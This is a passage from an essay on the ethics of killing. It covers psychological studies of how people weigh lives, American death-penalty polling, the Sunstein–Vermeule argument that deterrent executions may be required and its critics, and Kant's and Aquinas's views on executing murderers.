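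This argument works against the usual ban on killing, which protects only the innocent, but not in the same way against Grisez's later view that every intentional killing of a human being is wrong. An official who accepts that view doesn't have to estimate the chance that a prisoner is innocent before deciding whether to sign a death warrant. He knows that he would be having a man killed, and that rules it out, whether the prisoner is the first or the hundredth. Risk can still cause difficulty in other cases, such as when a surgeon who holds this view isn't sure that an organ donor is dead. And a sniper who holds it has to let both skiers go on and kill twenty people, even if she is certain that they are murderers, unless she truly intends only to stop them.

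## How people weigh killing against saving lives

Philosophers on all sides of this debate appeal to what most people would say about a surgeon, a sniper or a city under threat. Since the 1990s, psychologists have asked people such questions directly. Some answers suggest that people give certain wrongs infinite weight, while others suggest that most people will trade lives against each other, sometimes at surprisingly low rates.

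### Values that people refuse to trade

In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied protected values, which people say they would not trade for anything, especially money. Many concern nature, such as the survival of a species. Someone who holds a protected value says that a certain act is unacceptable however great its benefits, which amounts to giving the act infinite weight.

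Baron and Spranca proposed that protected values come from rules about actions rather than opinions about outcomes. If so, a person with a rule against destroying species might think destroying one is as wrong as destroying ten. She might also care more about not destroying a species herself than about how many survive, just as a deontologist's constraint against killing applies to her own killings.

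Later experiments gave this idea some support. In three experiments reported in *Protected values and omission bias*, Ilana Ritov and Baron found that people's tendency to object more to causing harm than to allowing it was stronger when a protected value was at stake. A scenario that Baron has used illustrates this tendency. A food convoy is heading to a refugee camp, and redirecting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp would die. People who refuse to redirect it seem to mind the deaths they would cause more than the deaths they would allow.

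Carmen Tanner and Douglas Medin found the opposite in a 2004 paper also called *Protected Values*. Their participants with protected values tended to prefer acting, and more often felt obliged to act than forbidden to act. If that is right, people can treat saving lives as an absolute duty too. Someone who believes in both an absolute duty to save lives and an absolute ban on killing can't obey both when the only way to save n people is to kill one.

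The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls an exchange of something sacred for money a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred things a tragic one. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars either on a liver transplant for a young boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the boy. But when he had to choose between the boy and another sick child, they thought better of him for taking a long time.

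Participants who thought less of the administrator for hesitating when weighing a life against money reacted much as Anscombe did to people who calculate whether to execute an innocent man. However, they approved of careful thought when there were lives on both sides. Their reactions fit the view that lives have lexical priority over money, but don't support the view that one life has infinite weight against others.

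People are also less firm about protected values than they first seem. When experimenters asked people to think of counterexamples, some gave up the claim that their value was absolute. People claimed fewer protected values when the violation was smaller or less likely. When two protected values conflicted, participants resolved the conflict much as they would between ordinary values, though they tended to think such conflicts don't happen in reality.

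If people gave these violations infinite weight, a lower probability would make no difference to them. An absolutist rule that ignores risks below some cut-off would explain why probability matters to them, but not why the size of the violation does. People who say "no matter how great the benefits" may not have thought of benefits that are great enough. Baron (1997) warned in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that people asked to put numbers on their values often ignore quantity, and that some of their answers express moral opinions about actions. Such answers are therefore weak evidence that anyone gives a life infinite weight.

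### From five lives to five hundred

Experiments on killing often use the footbridge case, in which a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley only by pushing a man into its path. Most people say the bystander shouldn't push him. But someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may give the killing infinite weight or a finite weight, such as that of six lives. Researchers have to raise the number of people saved to find out which.

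In experiments published in 2014, Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon compared killing one person to save a handful with killing one to save hundreds. People were more willing to kill when it saved more lives. Some participants had to answer under time pressure or while remembering something else, which made them less willing to kill to save a few people but had little effect when the number saved was large. So people do not seem to need much deliberate calculation to decide that 500 lives can outweigh one killing.

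In 2006, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon asked people about killings that would prevent a catastrophe. They asked separately whether the killing broke a moral rule and whether it was wrong, all things considered. People could think that someone had broken a rule without having done wrong. This is close to what Ross believed. An absolutist would say that breaking the rule made the killing wrong, and a simple utilitarian would not think there was a rule to break.

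These experiments usually allow only two answers. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a study of ethical decisions in the military, points out that a yes-or-no question can hide finer trade-offs. The footbridge case has only two options, pushing the man or not, but a government at war can often choose how many people to kill. Someone who thinks it should kill a few people, but fewer than would save the most lives, can't express that view with a yes or no.

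### A war with intermediate choices

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked people to weigh killing some people against saving others. In their main example, country A is certain to win a war against country B. If A uses only conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die, about half from each side, but almost no civilians. If A kills 4 million of B's civilians by bombing, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A can also choose something in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians it kills. Participants were asked what A ought to do.

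The researchers recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016. Each considered 21 versions of the war, in which killing one civilian would save between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. They answered all 21 when the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. Before or after this, they also answered all 21 when either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

Seventy-one percent of the participants chose at least once to sacrifice some civilians, but not the number that would save the most lives. Most of these people did so repeatedly, so accidental choices can't explain the result. Participants also wanted to save a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian's death would save more of them. Only 21% made the same extreme choice every time, with some always saving every soldier and others always sparing every civilian.

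People who compromise between two values may have weighed them carefully, or they may be confused and unable to decide. To tell these apart, Guzmán and colleagues borrowed a test from economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which checks whether a shopper's purchases could all come from one set of preferences.

Suppose a participant chooses an outcome in which 2 million civilians and 2 million soldiers survive over one in which 6 million soldiers survive but no civilians. In another version of the war, the mixed outcome saves half a million more soldiers, and the soldiers-only outcome saves a million fewer. If she now switches to the soldiers-only outcome, no single ranking can explain both choices, because the option she first chose has improved and the one she rejected has become worse. The test counts contradictions like this one, including those that appear only across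 a chain of several choices.

A participant could contradict herself up to 152 times in the 21 versions. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 contradictions. A tougher comparison used simulated people who had no ranking of their own, but whose answers depended on the number of soldiers saved in the same way that real participants' answers did on average. Their median was 45. When neither group had wanted the war, 71% of real participants never contradicted themselves and 94% did so at most seven times.

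Those figures slightly overstate the participants' consistency, because anyone who always gives the same extreme answer passes automatically. But even among the people who compromised, 59% had no contradictions and 92% had seven or fewer. By comparison, only 39% of simulated people who had a perfect ranking but made one random mistake had no contradictions.

Guzmán and colleagues also estimated how much weight the average participant gave to civilians and soldiers, with the two weights adding up to one. Civilians had a weight of 0.61 when neither group had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. People therefore gave less weight to those who had willingly taken part.

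In the researchers' formula, an extra survivor counts for less when more of that group are already safe, so the weights are not exchange rates. With a weight of 0.61, one more surviving civilian is worth about 1.25 more soldiers if equal numbers of each survive, and about 2.5 if four soldiers survive for every civilian. Both figures are far below the 100 lives a threshold deontologist might demand.

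But the figure may be low largely because of the example. Country A's own troops will kill many of the soldiers if it doesn't bomb the civilians, so it is partly choosing whom to kill, whereas the surgeon can avoid killing anyone. The highest ratio was also only seven to one. A participant who would kill one civilian only to save at least 100 soldiers would have spared the civilians in every version, giving the same answers as an absolutist.

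The experiment also started an argument about how people reach these judgements. The American psychologist Joshua Greene explains moral dilemmas as a conflict between an emotional alarm against doing harm and slower reasoning about costs and benefits. He and Fiery Cushman had suggested that the alarm acts as an absolute demand, which people can't weigh against anything else. Guzmán and colleagues pointed out that every compromise kills some civilians, so none should satisfy such a demand. Greene replied that his model doesn't rule out compromise. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered that the model still can't explain why the compromises were so consistent. Most participants did not treat the ban on killing civilians as absolute, whoever is right about the mechanism.

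People may weigh killing against saving lives differently outside an experiment. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* (2025) argues that real life doesn't offer such clear-cut death tolls, so it is uncertain how far people make these trade-offs in practice. A governor considering an execution, for example, isn't told how many murders it will prevent.

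### What Americans think of executions

Opinion polls on the death penalty measure support for a real policy, but their questions seldom mention numbers of lives. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report that 66% of American adults favour it for people convicted of murder and 32% oppose it. Their figures come from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 people, nearly all online, in July 2026. But Gallup polled 1,200 adults that October and found only 49% in favour and 45% opposed. According to Jones (2026), in *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*, this was the first time since 1971 that Gallup had found support below 50%.

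The two main survey questions are almost the same. Pew asks whether people "favor or oppose the death penalty for persons convicted of murder". Gallup (2024) asked whether they were "in favor of the death penalty for a person convicted of murder". But Gallup asked by telephone, and people are less likely to support executions when they have to tell an interviewer.

*Death penalty draws more Americans' support online than in telephone surveys* (Daniller and Kiley, 2021) compares three pairs of Pew surveys from 2019 and 2020, each pair conducted online and by telephone at about the same time. Support for the death penalty was 9 to 13 percentage points higher online each time. In the summer of 2020, for example, it was 65% online and 52% by telephone. One possible reason is that some supporters don't want to admit their view to a stranger. If so, the online figures are probably more accurate.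 The gap was larger among Democrats (17 points) than among Republicans (nine).

Pew's and Gallup's 2026 estimates of support for the death penalty differed by 17 points. If the effect of telephone interviewing is still 9 to 13 points, 4 to 8 points remain unexplained. Sampling error and events at the time could each explain some of that. Miller (2026), in *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*, notes that Gallup began its interviews the day after Tennessee tried and failed to execute Christa Pike, who survived two doses of pentobarbital.

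The two polls' opposite trends are harder to explain. Between 2021 and 2026, support rose from 60% to 66% in Pew's online surveys and fell from 54% to 49% in Gallup's polls. A constant telephone effect can't account for this. Some of the movement may be noise, since Pew's 2021 figure was unusually low, and Catholic Standard's *Poll* (2026) reports that Gallup considers its latest result statistically similar to the 52% it found a year earlier.

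Wording matters more when the polls ask about morality. Pew found that 68% think the death penalty is morally justified "when someone commits a crime like murder". *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable* (Bedard, 2026) reports that only 52% called it morally acceptable when Gallup asked in May 2026 about a list of 19 practices, including gambling and cloning humans. Telephone polling probably doesn't explain all of this gap either, because in 2020 Pew's telephone survey found 61% on its question and Gallup found 54% on its own. Pew's mention of "a crime like murder" may make people think about the victim, which they may not do when working through a list of social issues.

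### Supporters who expect mistakes

Pew also asked people to choose between two statements about innocence. 73% chose "some risk" that an innocent person will be executed, while only 25% said the safeguards are good enough to prevent any such execution. Since 66% favour the death penalty, many of its supporters must accept that it may kill someone innocent.

| Statement | All adults | Supporters | Opponents |
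|---|---|---|---|
| The death penalty is morally justified for a crime like murder | 68% | 90% | 26% |
| It deters people from committing serious crimes | 39% | 50% | 17% |
| There are adequate safeguards for the innocent | 25% | 32% | 11% |

About a third of people who favour executions trust the safeguards to protect the innocent. Nearly all the rest, about two-thirds of supporters and roughly 44% of all adults, accept some risk that an innocent person will be executed. These people seem to give the killing of an innocent person a finite weight, since they think something else can outweigh the risk of it.

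Only half of death penalty supporters think it deters serious crime, so about a third of all adults favour it without believing that it does. Those who accept the risk of executing innocent people can't be doing so for the sake of deterrence, though they may think executions protect people in another way, such as by making sure that a murderer never kills again. But since 90% of supporters call the penalty morally justified, many of them are probably retributivists, who believe that punishment is justified because the offender deserves it. A retributivist who accepts the risk is weighing innocent lives against justice, so the number of murders prevented may not matter to her.

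Still, someone can accept "some risk" and give an innocent life infinite weight. An absolutist might think the risk is one in a million and ignore it, or believe that the state must never execute anyone it knows to be innocent but may make honest mistakes. Another supporter could think that one execution in twenty kills an innocent person and care very little about it. Pew's results can't distinguish between these people because Pew didn't ask how large they think the risk is.

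A pollster could learn more by giving people specific numbers. She could ask whether they would support executions if one in every 100 prisoners executed were innocent, then if one in ten were, and vary the number of murders that each execution prevents. People who give innocent lives a finite weight should accept more mistakes when executions save more people, while those with a fixed limit on the risk of killing an innocent person should oppose executions above that limit, however many murders they would prevent.

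### Consistent people who disagree

Even perfect data on the weights people use wouldn't show whether they are right to use them. In the war experiment, a person who spares every civilian in all 21 versions is consistent, and so is someone who kills as many civilians as it takes to save every soldier. They disagree about whether to kill millions of people, and the consistency test can't show which of them is mistaken.

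Cook would settle such disagreements by averaging people's considered judgements, but the average depends heavily on the example. If killing one person counted only as much as losing 1.25 lives, as the war experiment suggests for some outcomes, the surgeon could kill one patient to save two, which hardly anyone accepts. Averaging can't settle whether an execution is more like bombing a city or cutting up a patient, and someone who wanted a weight for executions would have to decide that.

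The experiment does challenge philosophers who say that a killing and the lives it would save are incommensurable. Ellis couldn't see what anyone could base such a comparison on, yet most participants made 21 of them with few or no contradictions. He could reply that people can rank things consistently for no good reason, as a child might rank numbers by how much she likes them. But he can no longer suggest that people who claim to weigh a killing against its benefits are only pretending to have a stable ranking.

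Majority opinion is no better a guide to the right weight. In Gallup's polls, support for the death penalty was 42% in 1966, 80% in 1994 and 49% in 2026. If the majority were always right, executing murderers would have been wrong in 1966 and right in 1994, even if nothing about the murders, trials or executions had changed.

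## Whether a state that refuses to execute is responsible for murders

Defenders of the death penalty usually argue that the state may execute murderers. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) went further, arguing that if executions deter enough murders, the state must carry them out, because refusing condemns innocent people to death. One of them was inclined to be sceptical of the death penalty on moral grounds.

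### From eighteen murders to a duty

The argument starts from an estimate that each execution prevents about eighteen murders. Many experts reject the studies behind that figure. Sunstein and Vermeule asked what would follow if it were true, without vouching for it, and accepted that their case for the death penalty would fail if executions did not deter murder.

Sunstein and Vermeule then compare two packages of policies. Package A contains prison, life sentences without parole and programmes to stop released prisoners from reoffending. Package B adds the death penalty. Suppose B would lead to ten executions a year. A government that chooses A spares ten murderers, and 180 other people are murdered. The government has to have some policy, so they deny that choosing A is a failure to act.

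A deontologist may agree and still say that the state must not kill. Sunstein and Vermeule answer that most modern deontologists think the prohibition on killing can be overridden, and that saving eighteen lives by taking one is plausibly enough to override it. They cite Kagan's remark that a low threshold might permit killing one person to save ten.

An override of the constraint against killing might permit a killing without requiring it. Sunstein and Vermeule admit in a footnote that "permitted or obliged" would be more precise. But they think it would be odd if someone were allowed to break a constraint to save many lives and also allowed to let those people die. This is more convincing for a government than for a passer-by, since protecting people from violence is part of a government's job. They have in mind a duty to keep the death penalty available, not to impose it in every case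 of a certain kind.

### Choosing a policy and killing people

Sunstein and Vermeule think the distinction between acts and omissions makes little sense for a government, so they reject the objection that the state kills the prisoners it executes but only fails to save the people whom murderers kill. If a state gave only light punishments to people who murdered African-Americans, nobody would accept the excuse that it had only failed to act. They also imagine an absolute monarch who defines murder, sets the limits of self-defence and fixes every prison term. When her subjects kill each other, she claims a private person's freedom not to get involved, even though her rules help determine how often they kill.

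"Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?", by Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, allows that the distinction between acts and omissions may make sense for individuals. People who injure others usually have worse characters than people who fail to help, and a general duty to help would take away much of everyone's freedom. But Sunstein and Vermeule argue that a government can't object that protecting its citizens would take away its freedom, and that the character of its officials has little bearing on whether a policy is right.

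This shows that a state can be to blame for murders it fails to prevent, but not that it has killed the victims or done something as bad as killing them. Governments aren't unusual in having to choose. The surgeon with five dying patients also has to choose between a Package A, which is drugs and dialysis, and a Package B, which adds the organs of a healthy man. He has a duty to care for the five and knows they will die if he chooses A, yet he doesn't kill them by choosing it.

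Sunstein and Vermeule could reply that the surgeon has no control over how people fall ill, whereas murderers decide whether to kill partly based on the punishments the state sets. But the decision is still the murderer's, and he breaks the state's law when he kills. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought each person is specially responsible for what he does, rather than for what other people do. In his example, a tourist named Jim comes across gunmen who are about to shoot twenty people. Their leader offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots the other one. A utilitarian would tell Jim to shoot, but Williams thought it was not so clear that he should.

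Sunstein and Vermeule answer that if Jim were a police officer whose job was to save the twenty, he might well have to shoot. They doubt that even a tourist can disclaim responsibility for nineteen unnecessary deaths. But Jim's killing is easier to justify than an execution in one respect, because his victim would die even if he refused to shoot, while the state could keep a prisoner in a cell for life. His victim, though, has done nothing wrong, unlike most people on death row.

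In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, the legal scholar Youngjae Lee thinks the argument has an absurd implication. Congress repealed all federal speed limits in 1995, and some states then raised their own. A study he cites attributes 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. If a government kills everyone who dies because of its choice of policy, then Congress killed those 12,545 people.

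Sunstein and Vermeule don't have to say that Congress should have kept the speed limits, because they claim a duty to execute only where the government must weigh lives against lives, and a lower speed limit mostly saves lives by making trips slower. But they have to say whether Congress killed the people who died because the limits were dropped. If it did, then a government may sometimes kill thousands of people so that others can drive faster. If it didn't, then a government that chooses Package A doesn't kill the victims of murder either.

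### Who escapes the argument

Sunstein and Vermeule say their argument fails to reach only those deontologists who both keep the act–omission distinction for states and reject any override of the rule against killing. An official who gives lexical priority to not killing compares policies first by how many people the state kills. Suppose one execution would prevent eighteen murders. If those murders wouldn't count as killings by the state, executing means one state killing and refusing means none, so she refuses. If they would count, refusing means eighteen state killings, so she has to execute. An official who keeps the distinction but accepts an override may decide that saving eighteen lives is enough to justify the execution.

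Eighteen lives may also not be enough. A deontologist who would kill one person to save a hundred, but not to save eighteen, accepts that saving enough lives can justify killing and can still refuse to execute anyone. Nagel and Cook both mentioned fifty lives. Kagan was illustrating a low threshold, so his remark doesn't show that most deontologists would accept one. Sunstein and Vermeule's list of people who escape their argument should therefore include everyone who keeps the distinction and sets the threshold above eighteen.

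Anscombe could permit a state to execute the guilty without an override. Her account of responsibility also let her deny that a state murders anyone by sparing murderers.

Steiker argues in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* that accepting a threshold in no way commits someone to the death penalty, even if executions deter a substantial number of murders. She argues that appeals to catastrophe face special challenges when applied to criminal punishment. One difficulty is that the cases that persuade people to accept an override are usually temporary emergencies, such as a bomb that will destroy a city. Murder is a continuing problem, so a state that relied on the override would do so every year, and its courts would apply the exception routinely.

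If the threshold for justified killing is a ratio of lives saved to people killed, adding up the murders prevented by many executions doesn't bring the state any closer to it. At eighteen per execution, a hundred executions would prevent 1,800 murders, which someone might call a catastrophe averted. But the state would have killed a hundred people to prevent them, so the ratio would still be eighteen to one.

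### Victims nobody can name

Sunstein and Vermeule suspect that many people resist their argument because they neglect statistical lives. A prisoner on death row has a name, a face and a life story, while nobody can say which eighteen people his execution would save. They think that if the public could see those people, many objections to the death penalty would at least be weakened.

Sunstein and Vermeule support this with an experiment by Greene and his colleagues, who scanned people's brains while they considered trolley cases. Areas associated with emotion were far more active when people thought about pushing a man off a footbridge than when they thought about throwing a switch. Sunstein and Vermeule expect that imagining oneself as an executioner would have the same effect, but that hearing of eight to twenty-eight statistical deaths would not. They call the idea that such reactions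 are errors "a possibility and no more".

A murder victim matters just as much if nobody could have named her beforehand, so neglecting statistical lives is a mistake. But this mistake can't explain all the resistance. The surgeon's five patients have names, and their families may be sitting by their beds. The man on the footbridge can see the five people on the trolley track. Most people still refuse to kill one person to save either group.

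It also works against the prisoners. When a legislature chooses between the two packages, nobody knows who will be on death row in fifteen years or which of them will be innocent. Lawmakers who pass a death penalty statute are therefore choosing some statistical deaths as well as preventing others.

### What the state intends

Steiker accepts that a government has special duties to protect people, but in *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* she objects to how Sunstein and Vermeule extend that idea from regulation to criminal justice. To treat an undeterred murder as equivalent to an execution, they have to give up the distinction between killing on purpose and acting despite the risk, or even the knowledge, that people will die.

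Steiker's example, which Lee quotes, is a mother who fails to protect her child from a boyfriend who murders the child. The mother had a duty to protect the child, so doing nothing is no excuse, but which crime she is guilty of depends on her state of mind. It is negligent homicide if she should have known of the danger and didn't, manslaughter if she knew of a substantial risk and ignored it, and second-degree murder if she was practically certain that the child would die. It is first-degree murder only if she wanted the child dead. Steiker thinks a state that doesn't execute takes lives recklessly or knowingly at worst, while a state that executes takes them on purpose.

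In their example, Sunstein and Vermeule ask readers to assume that officials know roughly how many people will die under Package A. On the mother's scale, choosing Package A with that knowledge looks more like eighteen second-degree murders than negligence.

Sunstein and Vermeule doubt that intention matters much for a government. Regulators who reject a car safety rule don't intend anyone's death, but that doesn't excuse them. A criminal justice policy comes from voters, legislators, administrators and judges, and it is hard to say what they intend as a group. Lee thinks Sunstein and Vermeule sometimes appear to deny outright that the difference between intending and foreseeing matters for a state, both in the article and in *Deterring Murder*, their reply to critics. In that reply they again declined to say whether executions deter murder, and discussed only how people should judge the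 moral issues if deterrence were established.

Their doubt is reasonable about most policies but not about an execution. A death warrant names one person, and everyone involved is working towards that person's death. When Christa Pike survived her execution, nobody doubted that Tennessee had meant to kill her.

Lee has a different objection to Steiker. He imagines that only twenty of Picasso's paintings survive. A radical art student has stolen nineteen of them and plans to take them out on a yacht in a storm, but will return them if the owner destroys the twentieth. Destroying a painting on purpose is worse than losing one through carelessness, but the owner may still be right to destroy it because the other nineteen are at risk.

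Lee is right about the form of the argument, though a Kantian will say that people can trade paintings like this because paintings have a price. If purposeful killing is worse, one execution counts for more than one undeterred murder, but not necessarily for more than eighteen. To forbid the trade, Steiker must either give purposeful killing much more weight or adopt a rule against intending a death that holds however many murders the death would prevent.

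### Executions as punishments

Steiker's other main objection is that an execution is a punishment as well as a killing. A punishment can be unjust because it is out of proportion to the crime, because courts impose it unequally, or because it violates the offender's dignity. If a state hanged a shoplifter and this somehow prevented eighteen murders, the shoplifter could still rightly complain that he did not deserve to hang.

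Murderers are harder cases than shoplifters. In *The Death Penalty and Deontology*, Steiker (2011) notes that Kant assumed death was always a deserved and proportional punishment for murder. She thinks this assumption can be challenged because some murderers are less culpable than others and because of how the system distributes death sentences.

Sunstein and Vermeule cite figures showing that American courts imposed about 62 death sentences for every 1,000 murders in which a black offender killed a white victim, and about 7 for every 1,000 in which both were black. They argue that murder is even more arbitrary, and that its victims get no trial. In 2003, African-Americans made up 42% of the people on death row and 48% of murder victims, so they might gain more than any other group if executions deterred murder. Sunstein and Vermeule would reduce the disparities and keep the death penalty.

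This reply succeeds if the purpose of equality is to have as few arbitrary deaths as possible, whoever causes them. But a defendant is entitled to equal treatment from the court that sentences him, and telling him that murderers also choose their victims unfairly doesn't answer his claim against the court.

*Is Capital Punishment Immoral Even If It Deters Murder?* (2006) makes a related criticism of the United States. It accepts that a sufficiently just society could execute some people, but argues that American social injustice contributes to murder, especially among the poor. The country would therefore need substantial reform before its executions could be just, and by then it might not need them as a deterrent.

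Sunstein and Vermeule reject the suggestion that states should try better policies before resorting to executions. They argue that a state can pay for job training and also execute murderers, and that people will go on being murdered while it waits for the training to work. This answers the practical objection, but not the complaint of a prisoner who says that the state helped make him a murderer and now wants to kill him as an example to others.

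### What else the argument would allow

Blumenson (2007), in *Killing in Good Conscience*, argues that if a state should commit one wrong whenever it prevents eighteen similar ones, this reasoning extends beyond executions and would justify any injustice by the state that reduced similar injustices overall. He points out that people have defended torture and detention without trial in this way. He accepts that choosing the lesser evil may be right in some areas, but not when the state would violate the right to life or other fundamental rights.

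Sunstein and Vermeule accept part of this. They think the argument for banning state torture would be much weaker if torturing one torturer would prevent eighteen acts of torture. But they add that official torture might lead to more torture by weakening the taboo, and that officials might abuse the power. They see these as separate policies, each with its own facts, rather than steps on a slippery slope.

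They are less comfortable about executing the innocent, even if a show trial that framed one innocent person would deter eighteen murders. They reply that a government could do this only in secret, and that the secret would probably come out. They add that executing innocent people weakens deterrence, because people have less reason to obey the law if they may be executed even when they obey it. But these replies depend on the side effects of executing innocent people. When they suppose that executing an innocent person is the only way to save eighteen people, or eighty, or eighteen hundred, they write, "We are not sure how to handle such situations." They doubt that anyone's intuitions about such extreme cases are reliable.

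Steiker describes a case that avoids most of the side effects, in which a state punishes murderers by harming innocent members of their families. The state could announce the policy, so there would be no secret to keep. The policy wouldn't blur the line between the guilty and the innocent as show trials do, since anyone who wanted to protect his family could do so by not murdering people. It might even deter men who don't care whether they live or die.

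Sunstein and Vermeule's remaining defence is that nobody could learn whether such a policy worked without first trying it, which might itself be wrong. But a new government might inherit the evidence from a dictator who had already tried it. If that evidence showed that the policy saved eighteen lives for each relative killed, hardly anyone would think the government had to continue the policy.

The argument also has trouble with less culpable offenders. *Is Capital Punishment Immoral Even If It Deters Murder?* objects that it would allow the execution of children and mentally impaired people. Sunstein and Vermeule largely agree about children. If executing fifteen-year-old murderers significantly deterred the murder of other fifteen-year-olds, they see a strong argument that states would have to execute them, leaving aside whether the law allowed it.

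Sunstein and Vermeule stop short of endorsing execution for drunk drivers who kill, another of Steiker's examples. They say that reckless killings may stand on a different moral footing from murders, and that nothing in their argument rules out a constraint of proportionality against executing people for them. But if Package A is wrong because more people die under it, it shouldn't matter whether their killers were drunk drivers or murderers. By allowing for proportionality, Sunstein and Vermeule allow for a limit on punishment that doesn't always give way when breaking it would save more lives. Steiker claims the same sort of limit for murderers, and they can't show that she is wrong just by comparing the number of deaths.

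### A duty to protect and a duty to hold back

Lee concedes more to Sunstein and Vermeule than Steiker does, but he still rejects their conclusion. He agrees that the act–omission distinction is little help when the agent is a government. He says deontologists usually rely on a different distinction, between starting a sequence of events that leads to a death and allowing such a sequence to continue. But he doubts that either this distinction or the one between intending and foreseeing can relieve a state of responsibility when it has a duty to protect the victims.

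Lee tests the idea on Sophie, a character borrowed from the novel *Sophie's Choice*. She and her five children are in a wartime prison camp. Another prisoner, Bruno, murdered her husband and was never tried. A guard offers to free the children if she shoots Bruno. If she refuses, Bruno will go free and the children will stay in the camp, where there is a significant chance that they will die. By shooting Bruno, Sophie would be killing him herself, and on purpose, whereas by refusing she would only be allowing the danger to her children to continue. Lee doesn't think this difference settles the matter, because Sophie owes her children protection.

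A duty to protect people does not justify killing just anyone to save them. Lee thinks, for example, that a father may not kill a stranger to get organs for his five dying children. Sophie's case is harder partly because Bruno is a murderer, and Lee's comparison between Sophie and the state depends on both Bruno's guilt and her duty to her children.

In Lee's view, the state's duty to protect people comes with limits on how it may do so. The state forbids private revenge and claims the sole right to punish, and it can legitimately hold that power only if it convicts people on strong evidence and punishes nobody more than he deserves. Lee compares the state to a summer camp whose staff must get a parent's permission before giving a child medicine. Waiting may sometimes be bad for the child's health, which the staff have a duty to look after, but they must still wait because they are in charge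 of her only on the parent's terms.

The requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt is a limit of this kind. If courts convicted on weaker evidence, fewer killers would go free and some murders would be prevented. Sunstein and Vermeule defend the requirement by arguing that false convictions do more harm than false acquittals. Lee points out that their argument could also count against punishment. Any criminal justice system will punish some innocent people by accident, so depending on the numbers, a state might have a duty to stop enforcing the criminal law. He concludes that a state has conflicting duties, and that pointing to one of them doesn't show that it takes priority.

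This is the best explanation of why a duty to prevent murder need not become a duty to execute, but it protects some prisoners much better than others. The limits Lee defends concern proof and desert, so they protect people whose guilt is in doubt or who don't deserve to die. If a murderer is certainly guilty and does deserve to die, neither limit rules out executing him, and the state still has a duty to protect his potential victims. Lee's camp also makes an exception for emergencies, and he accepts that citizens might renegotiate the limits on the state. Someone who believed the figure of eighteen could argue that they should.

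### The premise that carries the dispute

Sunstein and Vermeule, Steiker and Lee all think a government is responsible for murders it could have prevented. They disagree about whether it is as responsible for them as for its own killings. If it is, the state should execute whenever each execution prevents more than one murder, and the estimate of eighteen murders prevented per execution is far higher than necessary. If it isn't, Sunstein and Vermeule have to rely on the override, which requires showing that saving eighteen lives is enough to justify an execution.

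To test the premise that undeterred murders count as the state's own killings, suppose again that executing an innocent man would prevent eighteen murders and have no side effects. If the premise is true, the state will kill either one innocent person or eighteen, and it should obviously kill one. Sunstein and Vermeule are not sure that it should. Anyone who is sure the execution would be wrong must think that, even for a government, killing someone is worse than failing to deter his murder.

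People also tend to judge officials more harshly for killing than for failing to prevent murders. If one governor cut the police budget knowing that three more people would be murdered as a result, and another had two innocent people shot, most people would want the first voted out and the second tried for murder. Sunstein and Vermeule observe that American courts generally don't hold governments liable under the constitution for failing to protect people from private violence, which they attribute largely to the limits of what judges can enforce. But voters don't face those limits, and hardly any of them would think the first governor was worse.

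Sunstein and Vermeule would say that such intuitions may be mistaken. They may be, but the premise then needs an argument that doesn't assume from the start that a state's failing to protect people is as bad as its killing them. Neither the fact that governments always choose between policies nor better studies of deterrence can provide that argument. Studies could make the dispute irrelevant by showing that executions prevent no murders, but if executions do prevent murders, studies can't establish how much worse it is to kill a person than to leave him unprotected.

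Many people would execute a murderer to prevent eighteen murders but would refuse to execute an innocent man for the same purpose. The claim that omissions count as acts can't explain this difference, since it is equally true or false in both cases. They must think that a murderer's life has less protection than other people's.

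## Whether a murderer's life is protected like any other

Absolutists who agree that no benefit justifies breaking the rule against killing can also reach opposite verdicts on executing a murderer, because they disagree about whom the rule protects. Kant thought the state had to execute murderers, and Thomas Aquinas thought it was allowed to. The Catholic Church, which long followed Aquinas, now teaches that the state must not execute them.

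### The last murderer on the island

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant imagined the people of an island agreeing to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He wrote that before they leave, they must execute the last murderer in their prison so that the murderer gets what his deeds deserve, and that if they don't, they share in his guilt. The execution can't deter anyone on the island or keep its people safe, because they are all leaving, so justice is the only reason left for it.

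Kant thought that executing a murderer respects his dignity. He held that a court may punish a man only because he has committed a crime, never merely as a means to someone else's good. Punishing him for what he chose to do treats him as responsible for his choices, which is not how people treat a dangerous dog. Kant also rejected a proposal to spare condemned prisoners who agreed to risky medical experiments, because he thought a court no longer does justice if it trades a punishment for some other benefit.

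This is a good argument for holding murderers responsible, but a life sentence does that too. To justify execution, Kant relied on the principle that a punishment should match its crime. He argued that even the most wretched life is nothing like death, so only death can match murder. But the principle gives strange results for other crimes. Kant recommended castration for rape, and hardly anyone who supports executing murderers would agree with that.

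Kant also allowed exceptions. If so many people had taken part in a murder that executing them all would leave the state without subjects, he thought the sovereign could deport them instead. So even Kant let the survival of the state override the duty to execute, though he didn't base this exception on the number of murders prevented.

### Why the ban might cover only the innocent

Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose work shaped Catholic moral teaching, held that nobody may ever kill an innocent person. But he thought public authorities could execute a dangerous wrongdoer for the good of the community, as a surgeon cuts off a diseased limb to save the body.

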